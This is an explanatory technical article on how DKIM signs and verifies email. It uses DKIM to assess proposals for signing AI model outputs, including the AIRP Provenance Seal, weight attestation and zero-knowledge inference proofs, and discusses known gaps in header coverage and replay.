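# Signing AI outputs with keys published under a provider's domain: lessons from DKIM email signatures

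## How a domain signs an email and how the receiver checks it

DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) is an internet standard that lets the owner of a domain, such as example.net, sign the email its servers send. The receiving server checks the signature with a key that the owner has published under the same domain, usually before the recipient opens the message. Companies that run AI models also own domains, so in principle they could publish keys under them and sign the text, images, audio or video their models produce. How far the comparison holds depends on the details of DKIM, especially the rather narrow meaning of a valid signature.

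Email needed a way to check senders because its original protocols let a sending machine claim any domain as its own, as Kitterman (2014) notes in *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email*. A fraudster can therefore put a bank's address in the From line, and the mail system will carry the message like any other.

### Hashes, keys and the domain name system

A cryptographic hash function turns a text or file of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a hash. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and a good function makes it infeasible to find two inputs with the same hash. DKIM's usual function, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, which take up 44 characters in base64, a way of writing binary data using letters, digits and a few symbols. For example, the hash of an empty email body normally starts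 with "frcCV1k9".

A key pair consists of a private key, which its owner keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. To make a digital signature, the owner combines the private key with the hash of a message. Anyone with the public key can check whether the signature matches the hash, but can't use that key to make a new signature.

In RSA, the signature algorithm that every DKIM verifier has to support, the public key is a large number n, the product of two secret primes, together with an exponent e, normally 65,537. The private key is another exponent, u. The owner pads the hash to a number m of the right size and computes the signature σ = mᵘ mod n, the remainder after dividing mᵘ by n. The verifier computes σᵉ mod n, which gives back m because of how the owner chose u. The verifier then compares the result with the padded hash of the message that arrived. Anyone who could factor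 n into its two primes could work out u, so n has to be too large to factor in practice.

The verifier still needs the right public key, which DKIM makes available through the domain name system (DNS), the public directory that maps names to data. For example, DNS turns a name like example.net into the numerical address of a server. Whoever controls example.net also controls the entries for names that end in example.net, and any computer on the internet can read them. DKIM keeps public keys in text (TXT) records, a type of entry that holds free text. The verifier reads the key directly from the domain's entries, without a certificate authority, which is an organisation that vouches for the link between a name and a key.

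### One signature from start to finish

An email consists of a header and a body. The header is a series of named fields such as From, To, Subject and Date, and the body is everything below them, attachments included. Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy (2011), in *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures*, define a further header field that holds the signature and everything a verifier needs in order to check it. A sample, without some optional parts, looks like this:

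```
DKIM-Signature: v=1; d=example.net; s=brisbane; a=rsa-sha256;
   l=200; c=relaxed/simple; t=1117574938; x=1118006938;
   h=from:to:subject:date:keywords:keywords;
   bh=MTIzNDU2Nzg5MDEyMzQ1Njc4OTAxMjM0NTY3ODkwMTI=;
   b=dzdVyOfAKCdLXdJOc9G2q8LoXSlEniSb...
```

Each item before an equals sign is a tag. The version (v), the algorithms (a) and the time of signing (t) need little comment. The others do most of the work:

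| Tag | Meaning | In the sample |
|---|---|---|
| d | The signing domain, whose owner takes responsibility for the message | example.net |
| s | The selector, a label that picks out one key among several under the same domain | brisbane |
| h | The signed header list: the header fields that the signature covers, in order | From, To, Subject, Date, Keywords (twice) |
| bh | The hash of the body | A dummy value, which decodes to the digits 1234567890 over and over |
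| b | The signature itself | Shortened here |
| x | The expiry time, in seconds since the start of 1970 | Five days after signing |
| l | The number of bytes of the body that the hash covers, from the beginning | 200 |
| c | The rules for canonicalization, first for the header and then for the body | "relaxed" for the header, "simple" for the body |

The l and x tags are optional. If the signer omits l, the hash covers the whole body. If the signer omits x, the signature has no expiry date. A verifier may ignore the expiry date even when there is one.

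The domain's outgoing mail server normally signs the message, and the author need not know about it. The server first puts a copy of the body into a standard form (canonicalization) so that harmless changes on the way, such as extra blank lines at the end, will not break the signature. It then hashes the first 200 bytes of that copy and writes the result into bh.

Next comes the header. The server collects the fields in the signed header list, in the order of the list. Suppose the message has one Keywords field. The sample lists Keywords twice because a second, empty place in the list means that nobody can add another such field later without breaking the signature, one of several choices about coverage that the standard leaves to the signer. After these fields the server places the DKIM-Signature field itself, complete except that b is still empty. It hashes the whole sequence, signs that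 hash with the private key and fills in b. With H for the hash function, and with header and body both in canonical form, the two operations are:

```
bh = H(first l bytes of the body)
b  = Sign(private key, H(listed header fields, then the
          DKIM-Signature field with b left empty))
```

In the second line, the signature covers the DKIM-Signature field, which contains the body hash, so it indirectly covers the body too. The field also contains the domain, the selector, the expiry time and the length limit, so altering any of them invalidates the signature. The server then adds the finished field to the top of the message and sends it. Canonicalization affects only the copy used for hashing, so the text goes out as the author wrote it, and mail software that doesn't support DKIM can deliver and display it as usual.

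The receiving server works through the same material from the other end:

1. It reads the tags. If a required one is missing, or if the signed header list does not include From, the signature fails. The server may also fail a signature that had already expired when the message first reached the receiving organisation.
2. It joins the selector, the fixed label `_domainkey` and the signing domain into one name, `brisbane._domainkey.example.net`, and asks DNS for the TXT record there. The answer is another short list of tags, such as `k=rsa; p=MIGfMA0GCSqG...`, where k gives the type of key and p the public key in base64. An empty p means that the owner has withdrawn the key.
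3. It canonicalizes the body that arrived, hashes the first 200 bytes and compares the result with bh.
4. It rebuilds the sequence of header fields, again with b empty, hashes it, and uses the public key to check that b is a valid signature of that hash.

If all of this succeeds, the server reports success and the name in d. A missing key or a mismatch in step 3 or 4 is a permanent failure. If a DNS server does not answer, the failure is temporary, and the receiver can try again later. Crocker and colleagues advise receivers to treat a message whose only signature has failed like an unsigned one.

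People seldom see the signing or the checking. In an appendix, Crocker and colleagues follow a message from composition to delivery. Joe SixPack writes to Suzie Q with the subject "Is dinner ready?". The sending server adds a signature. The receiving server checks it, records "dkim=pass" in a header line that it adds, and delivers the message to Suzie Q.

Suppose an attacker between the two servers changes a word in the first line of the body. The new hash no longer equals bh, so step 3 fails. If the attacker also replaces bh with the hash of the altered text, step 3 succeeds, but step 4 fails because the DKIM-Signature field is no longer the one that example.net signed. The attacker's remaining option is to remove the field and sign the altered message with a new key under another domain, such as example.org. Every step then succeeds, and the server correctly reports a valid signature by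 example.org. This report is misleading only to a reader who doesn't check which domain signed the message.

### What a valid signature means

In the sample, a pass shows that somebody with access to the "brisbane" private key signed the listed header fields and the first 200 bytes of the body, and that those parts have not changed since, apart from harmless differences that canonicalization removes. Only the owner of example.net, or somebody the owner has authorized, can publish a key under that name, so the receiver can treat the owner as responsible for the message. Crocker and colleagues make the slightly weaker claim that the signer takes "some responsibility". Similarly, a company's franking mark on an envelope shows that the letter went through the company's post room.

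A valid signature does not show that a message is true or safe to open. The check consists of hashing and arithmetic, so a fraudulent message can pass just as an honest one can. A large mail service signs what its customers write, and its filters will miss some harmful mail. Crocker and colleagues state that a domain can sign untrue header or body content, and they leave the receiver to decide how much to trust the signer.

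The only output DKIM requires is a domain name, so a signature does not identify an author either. The signer may add an identifier that looks like an email address in the optional i tag, but the signer alone decides what it means, and it need not correspond to a real mailbox. The standard does not require the signing domain to match the domain in the From address, so a mailing list can sign mail that its members wrote. A company can also let an outside marketing firm sign for its domain. The firm generates a key pair, and the company publishes the public key under a dedicated selector. Mail the firm signs then verifies as the company's, although nobody at the company has handled it.

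This check is reliable only if DNS returns the correct record. If an attacker could feed the verifier a false record for `brisbane._domainkey.example.net`, the verifier would check the signature against the attacker's key. DNSSEC, an extension that signs DNS data, addresses that risk, but DKIM does not depend on it. Crocker and colleagues present DKIM as "sufficient" for mail but add that "it is not intended to provide strong cryptographic proof about authorship or contents". They refer readers who need such proof to OpenPGP and S/MIME, two other systems for signing messages.

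The receiver gets a reliable name and not much else, but that name is very useful to a mail filter. The filter can keep a record of how mail signed by example.net has behaved and apply it to the next message, with some confidence that a stranger is not using the name. An unsigned message has no such name to attach a reputation to. A domain that signs a lot of spam damages its reputation. In practice, taking "responsibility" for a message in DKIM means putting the signer's reputation behind it, whether or not anyone there has read it.

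Two companion standards also use DNS. Under the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), a domain publishes a list of the machines allowed to send mail in its name, and receivers compare the sending machine with that list. DMARC, whose current version is the IETF's *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (2026), lets the owner of the domain in the From address publish a policy on what receivers should do with mail that fails authentication, and ask them for reports. (The IETF, or Internet Engineering Task Force, is the body that develops most internet standards, DKIM among them.)

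### From email to AI outputs

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) already publishes a standard for signing images, audio and video. It defines a format for signed provenance records, which describe where a piece of content came from and how it changed, and which users see as Content Credentials. Each record, or manifest, contains a set of statements about the content, a claim that connects those statements to a signer, and a signature (C2PA, 2025). One mandatory statement is a hard binding, a cryptographic hash that ties the manifest to the exact content. Verifiers rely on certificates from authorities on a list that C2PA maintains, rather than looking up the key in DNS. A valid manifest, like a valid DKIM signature, does not establish whether the content is true. Version 2.3 of the standard, which C2PA (2026) announced in February, extended manifests to plain text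 documents.

An encrypted connection assures a chatbot user's software that it is talking to the provider's server, but once the user copies a response somewhere else, nothing about its origin goes with it. *Sign your outputs*, a blog post from March 2026, lists the evidence a person could then offer that a model wrote something: a screenshot, which the post dismisses as useless; the provider's logs, which outsiders cannot check independently; or the person's own word. It proposes that AI companies sign every response and publish the public keys in DNS under their own domains. No major lab offered this at the time.

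Flores (2026), in *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*, worries more about the businesses between a model and its user. A routing service could charge for one model and secretly run a cheaper one. Somebody could obtain a model's weights outside the provider's channels and serve them under the provider's name. An intermediary could alter a response on its way to the customer. Flores argues that when the parties later disagree about what happened, nobody has evidence, and the account given by whoever ran the system prevails. The proposal borrows openly from email, with a signature modelled on DKIM, a list of authorised servers modelled on SPF, and a published signing policy modelled on DMARC. The document is an individual's draft, submitted to the IETF in August 2026, and is not a standard.

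Signing emails and signing AI outputs share the part that DKIM handles well, which is connecting exact bytes to a domain through a key that anyone can look up. But Flores's claim that the two problems are "structurally identical" seems too strong. An email arrives in a fixed format, with a header that has room for a signature, at a server whose operator has good reasons to check it immediately. A paragraph from a chatbot has no header. Somebody may paste it into a report and edit it, and years later someone may want to check where it came from. DKIM's designers did not plan for such late checks, and Crocker and colleagues state that archiving messages was not a design goal.

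The people involved may also want different things. A bank wants its customers to be able to recognise its mail, but a student who hands in a generated essay would rather nobody could trace it, and can submit the text without the signature.

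## What a provider's signature would claim: the published designs

DKIM's way of finding keys and making signatures does not depend on email. *DomainKeys Security Tagging (DOSETA)* (2011) separated those parts from DKIM so that other services could use them, and gave signing web pages and encrypting data as examples. It was an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF and that expires after at most six months.

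DOSETA has two layers. The lower one is a library of common parts: canonicalization, lists of tags and the lookup of keys in DNS. The upper one is a template for signing anything that divides into a header and content. The lookup is the same as DKIM's, down to the `_domainkey` label, because DOSETA sees no benefit in a separate label for each service. In principle, example.net could use its "brisbane" key for both mail and web pages.

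A new service has to define how its data fits the template, how the signature is sent with the data, and what a signature means. It may also store the keys elsewhere. Content without a header can still fit because the signature's own tags can serve as the header, so in theory the template covers a paragraph from a chatbot.

With a DKIM signature, a domain takes some responsibility for a message. The meaning of a signature on a chatbot's answer is harder to settle. It could mean only that the company's servers sent the answer, or it could mean that a particular model wrote it in reply to a particular question. The designs published in 2026 include the model's name in the signed data, which makes it tempting to assume the second meaning.

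### A key for each model

The March 2026 blog post that urged AI companies to sign every response stays fairly close to DKIM. Each model has its own name under the company's domain, and a TXT record at that name holds the model's public key. For an invented company and model, it would look like this:

```
model-4.models.example.com.  IN  TXT
    "v=llmsig1; k=ed25519; p=<public key in base64>"
```

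Ed25519 is a signature algorithm with much shorter keys than RSA. For each response, the company creates a short record of the model's name, the time, a request number, hashes of the input and output, and the length of each text in tokens (the word fragments that models process). It signs this record and sends it with the response.

Since the record contains only hashes of the two texts, a user can show it to someone without revealing the conversation. The user can disclose the texts later, and the other person can hash them and compare the results with the record. Hashing protects long texts better than short ones, because anyone who guesses a short prompt can confirm the guess by hashing it.

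The post also adds certificates, which DKIM doesn't use. The company acts as its own certificate authority, with a chain running from a root certificate down to a certificate for each model. A verifier follows the chain to the root, confirms that the model's certificate matches its DNS name, and checks the signature. It's not obvious what the chain adds unless an outside authority also signs the root, which the post leaves optional. The DNS record already holds the key, and the same company controls both the record and the chain.

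According to the post, a signature proves that a specific model produced a specific output from a specific input, but the evidence of which model it was is a name the company chose. DKIM's selectors have the same limitation. *DomainKeys Security Tagging (DOSETA)* gives "sanfrancisco" and "reykjavik" as examples of selectors for a company's offices, and a valid signature under "reykjavik" does not show that anybody in Iceland sent the message.

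### The Provenance Seal

The draft by Flores is more careful about this point and far more detailed. The original version, *The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026), is dated 3 August 2026. The current version, dated four days later, closes several gaps in the original and uses the name AIRP (Accountable Inference Reputation Protocol) because another proposal already used the acronym AIDP.

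An exchange begins when the user's software, which acts as the verifier, sends a request to the provider. With the request goes a random number of at least 128 bits, the exchange identifier. The provider's server runs the model, hashes the request as it arrived, and puts together the text to sign. With invented values, and for a response that the server sends piece by piece as the model generates it, the text might be:

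```
airp-seal/v1
register-entry:provider.example.entry
selector:aug2026
alg:ed25519
model:model-x-2026-07-01
provider:provider.example
exchange-id:q3Zt0c...
request-digest:sha-256=Xk81vP...
signed-at:2026-08-20T14:30:00Z
content-length:37

The capital of Australia is Canberra.
```

The server signs all of this with Ed25519. The seal consists of the eight fields from `register-entry` to `signed-at`, plus the signature. The verifier already has the answer, so it can count the bytes and rebuild the rest.

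The `register-entry` and `selector` fields identify the key. The provider fills in the `model` and `provider` fields as ordinary text. The other fields mostly deal with things that could go wrong between the provider and the user.

Suppose an intermediary records a sealed answer and sends it again when the same user next asks something. The old seal contains the old exchange identifier, so the user's software rejects it. This works only because the software chose the identifier itself, since it would have no way to recognise one that the provider had made up.

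The request hash addresses a different attack. An intermediary could replace the user's question with its own, forward it with the user's exchange identifier, and return the provider's unaltered answer. Without the hash, the seal would still be valid, and the user would see an authenticated answer to a question they hadn't asked. The original version lacked both the exchange identifier and the request hash.

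The signature covers the exact bytes that the provider served, so a copy with even a small change will fail verification. Flores also forbids line breaks inside the fields, because a line break could create what looks like an extra field, and two programs might then read the same signed text differently.

Most chatbots start to display an answer before the model has finished it, but a signature over the whole answer can't exist until the end. The provider therefore sends a "pre-seal" before the first word and a "terminal seal" after the last. The pre-seal has the same fields as the terminal seal but no content. It lets the software reject a response from the wrong provider, or from a model that the provider hasn't registered, before the user sees anything. The terminal seal covers the text, but the software can't detect changes made in transit until this seal arrives, when the user may already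 have read the answer.

If the terminal seal never arrives, the software reports an incomplete exchange rather than a false origin, because a dropped connection would look the same as an attack. The signed text of a pre-seal begins with a different line, `airp-preseal/v1`, so that nobody can pass off a pre-seal as a signature over content.

### The register and the DNS record

In DKIM, the TXT record holds the public key. Flores puts the keys in a Serving Register, a document with an entry for each provider. Each entry lists the provider's keys, the models the provider may name in a seal, the web addresses from which it serves them, and whether it promises to seal every response. A separate organisation, the registrar, signs and publishes the register. The verifier must already have the registrar's public key, since a key that came with the register could not show that the register is genuine.

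The provider's DNS record points to the register. For the provider in the sample seal, it might look like this, with the last value shortened:

```
_airp.provider.example.  IN  TXT
    "v=airp1; p=all; e=provider.example.entry;
     k=Zt4mW9...; r=https://registrar.example.org/current"
```

The `e` tag names the provider's entry, `r` gives the address of the register, and `p=all` means the provider promises to seal everything, so a missing seal is suspicious. The `k` tag contains a hash of the provider's whole set of public keys rather than a key, so a verifier that has only this record can't check a signature.

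The original record, under the label `_aidp`, had no `k` tag, so someone with the registrar's private key could forge an entry without controlling the provider's DNS. They could write a new entry under the same identifier, containing their own keys. The DNS record would still point to the right identifier, and the registrar's signature would be valid. Flores mistakenly argued at the time that a forger would also need control of the provider's DNS, because the DNS record determined which entry a verifier would consult. In the current version, a forger does need that control, because the forged keys would not match the hash in `k`.

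Flores keeps the register out of DNS because it is larger than a typical record, changes more often and benefits from a history of changes. These are good reasons to keep the lists of models and addresses out of DNS, but weaker reasons to keep the keys out. An Ed25519 public key is 32 bytes, the same size as the SHA-256 hash in the `k` tag, so a provider with one key could publish the key itself in the same space.

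The register also requires a registrar, an organisation that DKIM does not need. DOSETA's designers counted independence from certificate authorities as an advantage, and a registrar has some of the same power as those authorities. It can't forge a seal for a provider that publishes a `k` tag, but it can mark an honest provider as revoked or reinstate a retired key. It can also invent a complete entry for any provider without a `k` tag. The draft does not specify who would run a register, who would supervise the registrar or how a provider would get an entry.

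### The order of the checks

When a sealed response arrives, the user's software works through the following checks. A streamed response goes through them twice, once with each seal.

1. It looks up the `_airp` record of the provider that the user meant to contact, and finds that provider's entry in the register. It compares the keys in the entry with the hash in `k`. If they differ, or if the seal names another entry, it does not attribute the response to the provider.
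2. It checks that the registrar has not revoked the entry.
3. It looks for a seal. If there is none, the result depends on whether the provider promised to seal everything.
4. It compares the time of signing with the time of arrival.
5. It finds the key with the right selector, checks that the key is still good and verifies the signature. It takes the algorithm from the key, whatever the seal's `alg` field contains, and rejects the seal if the two disagree.
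6. It checks that the provider's name in the seal is the name in the entry.
7. It checks that the model is on the provider's list.
8. It checks that the web address it contacted is on the list too. If the address is missing but the seal is valid, it reports that somebody relayed the response.
9. It compares the request hash with the request it sent. If they differ, it tells the user but still accepts the response, because many services add their own instructions to a user's request for ordinary reasons.

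In step 4, the recommended limits for the signing time are 300 seconds before or after arrival. A signing time later than arrival can only come from clocks that disagree, while one too far in the past suggests that somebody kept the response and sent it again. The original draft allowed signing times up to 3,600 seconds in the past and had no exchange identifier, so an intermediary could repeat an old answer for up to an hour without detection.

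In the current version, 3,600 seconds is instead the recommended maximum age of a copy of the register. After an hour the verifier has to fetch a new one, so a provider that the registrar has revoked can't keep passing for days on an old copy. If the verifier can't get a new copy, it treats the response as unattributed.

The first check departs most from DKIM because the software has to take the provider's name from its own settings, not from the seal. A DKIM verifier looks up the key under whatever domain the signature names, so an altered message signed anew as example.org still passes. DMARC partly remedies this for email by comparing the signing domain with the domain in the From address, but a model's response has no From address. In Flores's words, a signed object that specifies its own authority "proves only self-consistency". Suppose the settings name provider A, but a routing service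 returns an answer with a valid seal from provider B. If the software used the seal to select the entry, it would find B's key, verify B's signature and report success.

This rule suits a customer's software, which knows which provider it meant to contact. It is less helpful to someone who receives the answer from a colleague a month later. That person can get the provider's name from the colleague and check the signature, but didn't choose the exchange identifier and so can't tell which conversation the answer belonged to. Flores accepts that an outsider learns only that the provider served these bytes in some exchange.

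### A signed model name and a model that ran

A valid seal shows that somebody with the provider's private key signed a statement naming a certain model. The draft states explicitly that this is not evidence that the named model did the computation. If a provider secretly substituted a cheaper model, the case that worries Flores most, it could still produce a valid seal naming the original one.

Suppose a customer pays a routing service for the expensive model X, and the service sends the request to the cheaper model Y at the same provider. The service could remove the seal, but if the provider has promised to seal everything, the customer's software will flag the missing seal. The service can't forge a seal for X without the provider's private key. If it passes on the real seal, the `model` field reads "Y" and the customer can see the substitution. This is also why step 8 accepts relayed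 responses. If the software rejected them, the real seal would never reach the customer.

Now suppose the provider makes the substitution. It runs Y, writes "X" in the `model` field and signs. All nine checks succeed, because X is on the provider's list and the signature is valid. Using a separate key for each model, as in the March blog post, would not help either, since the provider holds both keys.

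In this case the customer does gain a signed false statement that the provider will find hard to disown. But the statement is useful only if the customer discovers by other means that it is false, and the draft has no method for that. Under the draft, developers should describe a valid seal to users as attribution, without suggesting that it confirms the computation or the quality of the answer.

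An honest provider can also use a vague model name. If "model-x" covers several versions that the provider swaps from time to time, a seal shows only that the provider claims one of them answered. Flores recommends a separate name for each fixed set of weights, the numbers set by training that determine how a model behaves.

A more specific statement would also identify the model's weights. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed records from the training data to each output. For each output, the provider signs hashes of the response, the prompt and the weights, along with the model's name and version and details that identify the server and the time. Another record links the signing key to the server and the weights installed on it. Verifiers get the public keys from a fixed web address under the provider's domain, `/.well-known/model-keys`,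 rather than from DNS records.

Sharif argues that the provider then can't deny having generated a given output for a given input. But a provider willing to write a false model name can also write a false hash, and customers of a closed model can't check it because they don't have the weights. An auditor with access to the weights could. The hash also makes quiet changes harder for an honest company to overlook. The draft expired on 2 October 2026.

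Specialised hardware could supply evidence that does not come from the provider. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area and sign a measurement of what they loaded there. The signature depends on the chip maker's key. Sharif's record of the installed model has a field for such a measurement. *AIR v1* (2026), a draft from July, builds a receipt for a model's output around measurements from two existing systems, AWS Nitro Enclaves and Intel TDX. It does not yet cover graphics processors, on which most large models run.

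The other approach is to prove the computation mathematically. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a prototype called FlashProve, based on a type of proof known as a zkSNARK. Such a proof is short and shows that somebody carried out a computation correctly, without revealing the secret data that went into it. The secret data here are the weights, W. The provider first publishes a commitment C, a kind of fingerprint that fixes W without disclosing it. For an input x and a response y, the proof then establishes, in outline:

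```
There is a W such that  Commit(W) = C  and  Model(W, x) = y
```

The input x has to include any random numbers used to choose the model's words. If the provider runs Y but has published a fingerprint only for X, it can't produce a valid proof. DKIM, by contrast, was not designed to protect anyone from the signer. In the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, Сизов (2026) compares the idea to email signatures but notes that it works even when the impostor is the company that built the model.

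The proof connects a response to a fingerprint, but somebody still has to connect the fingerprint to a company and a product name. A provider could do that with a signature or a DNS record, once for each model. Customers would then no longer have to trust the provider about which model produced each answer.

The drawback is the overhead, which Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts at 70 to 95 times, whereas an Ed25519 signature takes a fraction of a millisecond. A provider might prove a small sample of its responses, or the few on which a lot of money depends, but is unlikely to prove every chat. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress", and according to Сизов neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans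 to deploy it. For now, a provider that wants to sign everything can make a statement about its model with each response, but proving every statement is impractical.

### What is in use

The appendix to the Flores draft, an individual submission with no IETF working group behind it, describes an open-source verifier with a mock provider for testing, and two demonstration domains that publish `_airp` records. A second party independently calculated the key hashes for those domains and got the same results, which suggests that this part of the specification is clear. The verifier does not yet handle pre-seals or fetch the register over the web. No real register or registrar is operating, and as of August 2026 Flores knew of no provider that signed its responses.

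Some related signing may already be in use. *AFiR SPICE Profile* (2026) reports that five mechanisms were handling production traffic in June, including signatures on a model's calls to other software, but signing those calls does not sign the model's answers to users. *The Crovia Seal* (En Nakhai, 2026), another individual draft, defines a receipt for AI outputs in yet another format. A verifier written for one of these designs could not read the others' receipts, whereas DKIM gave senders and receivers a single format.

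Signing is further along for the requests that AI agents and other automated programs send to websites. A website may want to admit a search engine's crawler and keep out a program that imitates it. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), written in the IETF's Web Bot Auth working group by employees of Cloudflare and Google, describes how a program can sign each request it makes. A header field called Signature-Agent gives the location of the program's public keys, which are in a directory at a fixed web address. As in Sharif's design, the keys are on a web server rather than in DNS records.

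*web-bot-auth*, an explanatory blog article, reports that Cloudflare already verifies these signatures in the products that filter traffic for its customers' websites. Cloudflare accepts only Ed25519 signatures and recommends that they expire after about a minute. If this account is right, this is probably the closest existing practice to a DKIM for AI, although it authenticates the program requesting a page, not AI output.

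That makes the task much easier. The program sends its request to one website, which checks the signature at once and can reject the request if the check fails. The program's operator wants the website to recognise the program, so neither has a reason to remove the signature. A signature that expires after a minute lasts long enough for a request but would be useless for a report that someone wants to check next year.

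A valid request signature also doesn't show what a model wrote, or even whether the program uses a model. The IETF's *WG Action*, which set the group's scope, limits the work to automated visits to websites meant for people. It excludes HTTP APIs, the interfaces through which software sends prompts to a model and receives the responses. It also excludes the identity of the person an agent acts for, so a website can learn which company's agent is visiting without learning who sent it.

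## Choosing which fields the signature covers

A signature protects only the data it covers, and DKIM lets the signer choose most of that data. The signer must include the From field, but every other header field is optional. If the signer leaves out the subject line, date or reply address, anyone who handles the message can change that field and the signature will still be valid. Designers of signatures for AI outputs face the same kind of choice about details such as the model's name, the time and the user's prompt.

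### What DKIM signers left out

Crocker and colleagues call the choice of fields "non-obvious". They advise signers to cover the "core" of the message, mainly the fields with addresses or text related to the body, such as Reply-To, Subject, Date, To and Cc. They advise against signing fields that often change on the way, such as Received, which each mail server adds to record that it handled the message. A change to a signed field can break the signature on a legitimate message. But an attacker can alter fields that are left unsigned. If the subject line is unsigned, for example, a spammer can resend a signed message with a one-line advertisement as its subject.

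In *A Large-scale and Longitudinal Measurement Study of DKIM Deployment*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022) examined how signers used this freedom. They obtained 464 million DKIM signatures from the March to October 2020 logs of Coremail, a large Chinese email provider. They kept one signature for each combination of domain and selector, which left about 2.25 million signatures from 2.2 million domains. Their percentages are shares of domains, so each domain counts equally, however many messages it sent.

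They considered seven fields essential, mostly because mail programs show them to users:

| Field | Share of domains that signed it |
|---|---|
| From | 100% |
| Subject | 99.7% |
| To | 86.7% |
| Date | 75.8% |
| Content-Type (how to interpret the body, for example as plain text or a web page) | 67.5% |
| Reply-To (where answers should go) | 11.4% |
| Cc | 8.5% |

Of the domains, 94.1% did not sign at least one of the seven fields. None signed all 20 fields that, by the researchers' count, the standard recommends.

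The researchers saw only the signatures, not the messages. Many ordinary emails have no Reply-To or Cc field, so some of these domains may have signed every essential field that was present. But if a signature doesn't cover Reply-To, an attacker can add that field later and direct the recipient's answer to another address, and the signature will still pass. A signer can prevent this because DKIM lets it list a field that the message doesn't contain, which in effect signs the field's absence. The 94.1% is therefore a reasonable measure of how many domains left gaps, though it doesn't show how often anyone exploited them.

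The standard allows receivers to ignore a signature that omits fields they consider essential. But a receiver that had required all seven fields in 2020 would have ignored signatures from almost every domain in the study.

### Repeated fields and unsigned endings

An attacker can also add a second copy of a field that the signature covers. The email format allows only one From field, but many mail systems accept messages with two. If the signed header list contains From once, the verifier hashes the lowest From field in the header and ignores any above it. A mail program that displays the upper field then shows an address that the signature doesn't cover.

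The remedy, known as oversigning, is to list a field once more than it occurs, as example.net's sample signature did with Keywords. For a message with one From field and one To field, the list might begin like this:

```
h=from:from:to:to:subject
```

The second "from" adds nothing to the hash at signing, but if somebody later inserts another From field, it matches that second entry and changes the hash. Crocker's *Headers that should not be automatically oversigned in a DKIM signature?* (2024), a message from one of the standard's editors to the IETF's DKIM mailing list, has a signature that lists eleven fields twice each, including Reply-To, which the archived message doesn't have.

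Wang and colleagues found that only 2.2% of domains oversigned any field. Some large providers did, including Yahoo and Mail.ru, and mail from such providers accounted for 12.8% of the signatures. Nearly all the domains that oversigned protected From, but only 603 protected Reply-To. The Reply-To count is probably too low, because a single entry protects a message that has no Reply-To field. Oversigning requires only a few more words in the list and no change to verifiers, so the researchers recommend that DKIM software do it by default. However, a mailing list that adds a protected field for a good reason will break the signature.

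The optional l tag sets a body-length limit, which lets the signer leave the end of the body unsigned. Mailing lists often add unsubscribe instructions there, and some antivirus products add a notice. With the limit, the signature stays valid after these additions, but also after an attacker adds fraudulent text. If Content-Type is unsigned too, the attacker may be able to make the mail program display only the added text. A limit of zero leaves the whole body unprotected. Crocker and colleagues warn signers to be "extremely wary" of the tag, and only 0.3% of the domains in the 2020 data still used it.

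Similar gaps can appear when a provider sends an answer piece by piece. The Provenance Seal draft by Flores treats a response with two final seals as invalid, so the user's software never has to choose between them. The software must also refuse to show any text that arrives after the final seal. Otherwise it could verify the text before the seal and then display the later text as if the signature covered it too.

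The draft leaves one choice of coverage to the provider. A streamed answer consists of small pieces of data called events, and the seal covers only the types of event that the provider's published rules count as content. If the rules left out the model's calls to other software, for instance, an intermediary could alter those calls without breaking the seal. An answer sent in one piece doesn't have this problem, because the seal covers its whole body.

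### Replay

Email also has a set of addresses that recipients don't normally see. When one mail server passes a message to another, it gives a return address and one or more delivery addresses, together known as the envelope. The receiving server uses the delivery addresses, whatever the To field contains. Blind copies (bcc) and mailing lists depend on this. The envelope is not part of the header or the body, so DKIM does not sign it.

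This makes replay possible. A spammer sends one message through a reputable provider, which signs it, and then resends the signed message to many people from other machines. Every copy passes the check and benefits from the provider's reputation. Signing more header fields wouldn't help, because the spammer wrote the message and has no need to change it. *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026) notes that replay also gets around any limit the provider set on how many messages the spammer's account could send.

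Crocker and colleagues knew about the attack in 2011 but had only partial remedies, such as having a large receiver look for an unusual number of messages with the same signature. They state that the expiry date is not meant as a defence, and a spammer can send many copies before a signature expires. DKIM could have covered the envelope, but ordinary forwarding to a new address would then have broken the signature.

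### What DKIM2 signs

DKIM2, the proposed successor to DKIM, removes most of the signer's choices. In the November 2026 draft by Clayton and colleagues, the signature covers every header field except those matching a list of 16 names and patterns, so there is no signed header list. The exceptions are fields that servers add in transit, such as Received; the signatures and results of some other authentication systems; and fields that matter only inside one organisation, including any whose name begins with "X-".

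Because every other header field goes into the hash, adding a second From field or a new Reply-To field breaks the signature even without oversigning. DKIM2 also drops the body-length limit, so the body hash covers the whole body, including attachments, except for empty lines at the end. The unsigned header fields remain a weak point, and the draft warns receivers not to rely on them for security decisions. A signature that covers this much would normally fail whenever a mailing list edited a message, so DKIM2 has the list record its changes in a form that receivers can undo.

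Each DKIM2 signature also records the envelope's return and delivery addresses. Suppose example.net signs a message to carol@example.org, and a spammer resends it unchanged to dave@example.com. The check fails at Dave's server because his address is not in the signature. The message can pass only if example.org adds its own signature with Dave's address in it, and that signature is evidence that example.org passed the message on. The spammer could instead remove all the DKIM2 fields and sign the message afresh, but would need a key for a domain that matches the From address.

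A forwarder that sends copies to several addresses has to mark its signature as "exploded". A large receiver that sees many forwarded copies without this mark has reason to be suspicious. Signatures more than 14 days old also fail, so receivers don't have to remember earlier messages indefinitely. According to the draft, these measures make replay "much more difficult", which seems fair. But they don't stop a forwarder that is willing to sign what it replays, and a small receiver that gets only one copy can't detect replay by counting copies.

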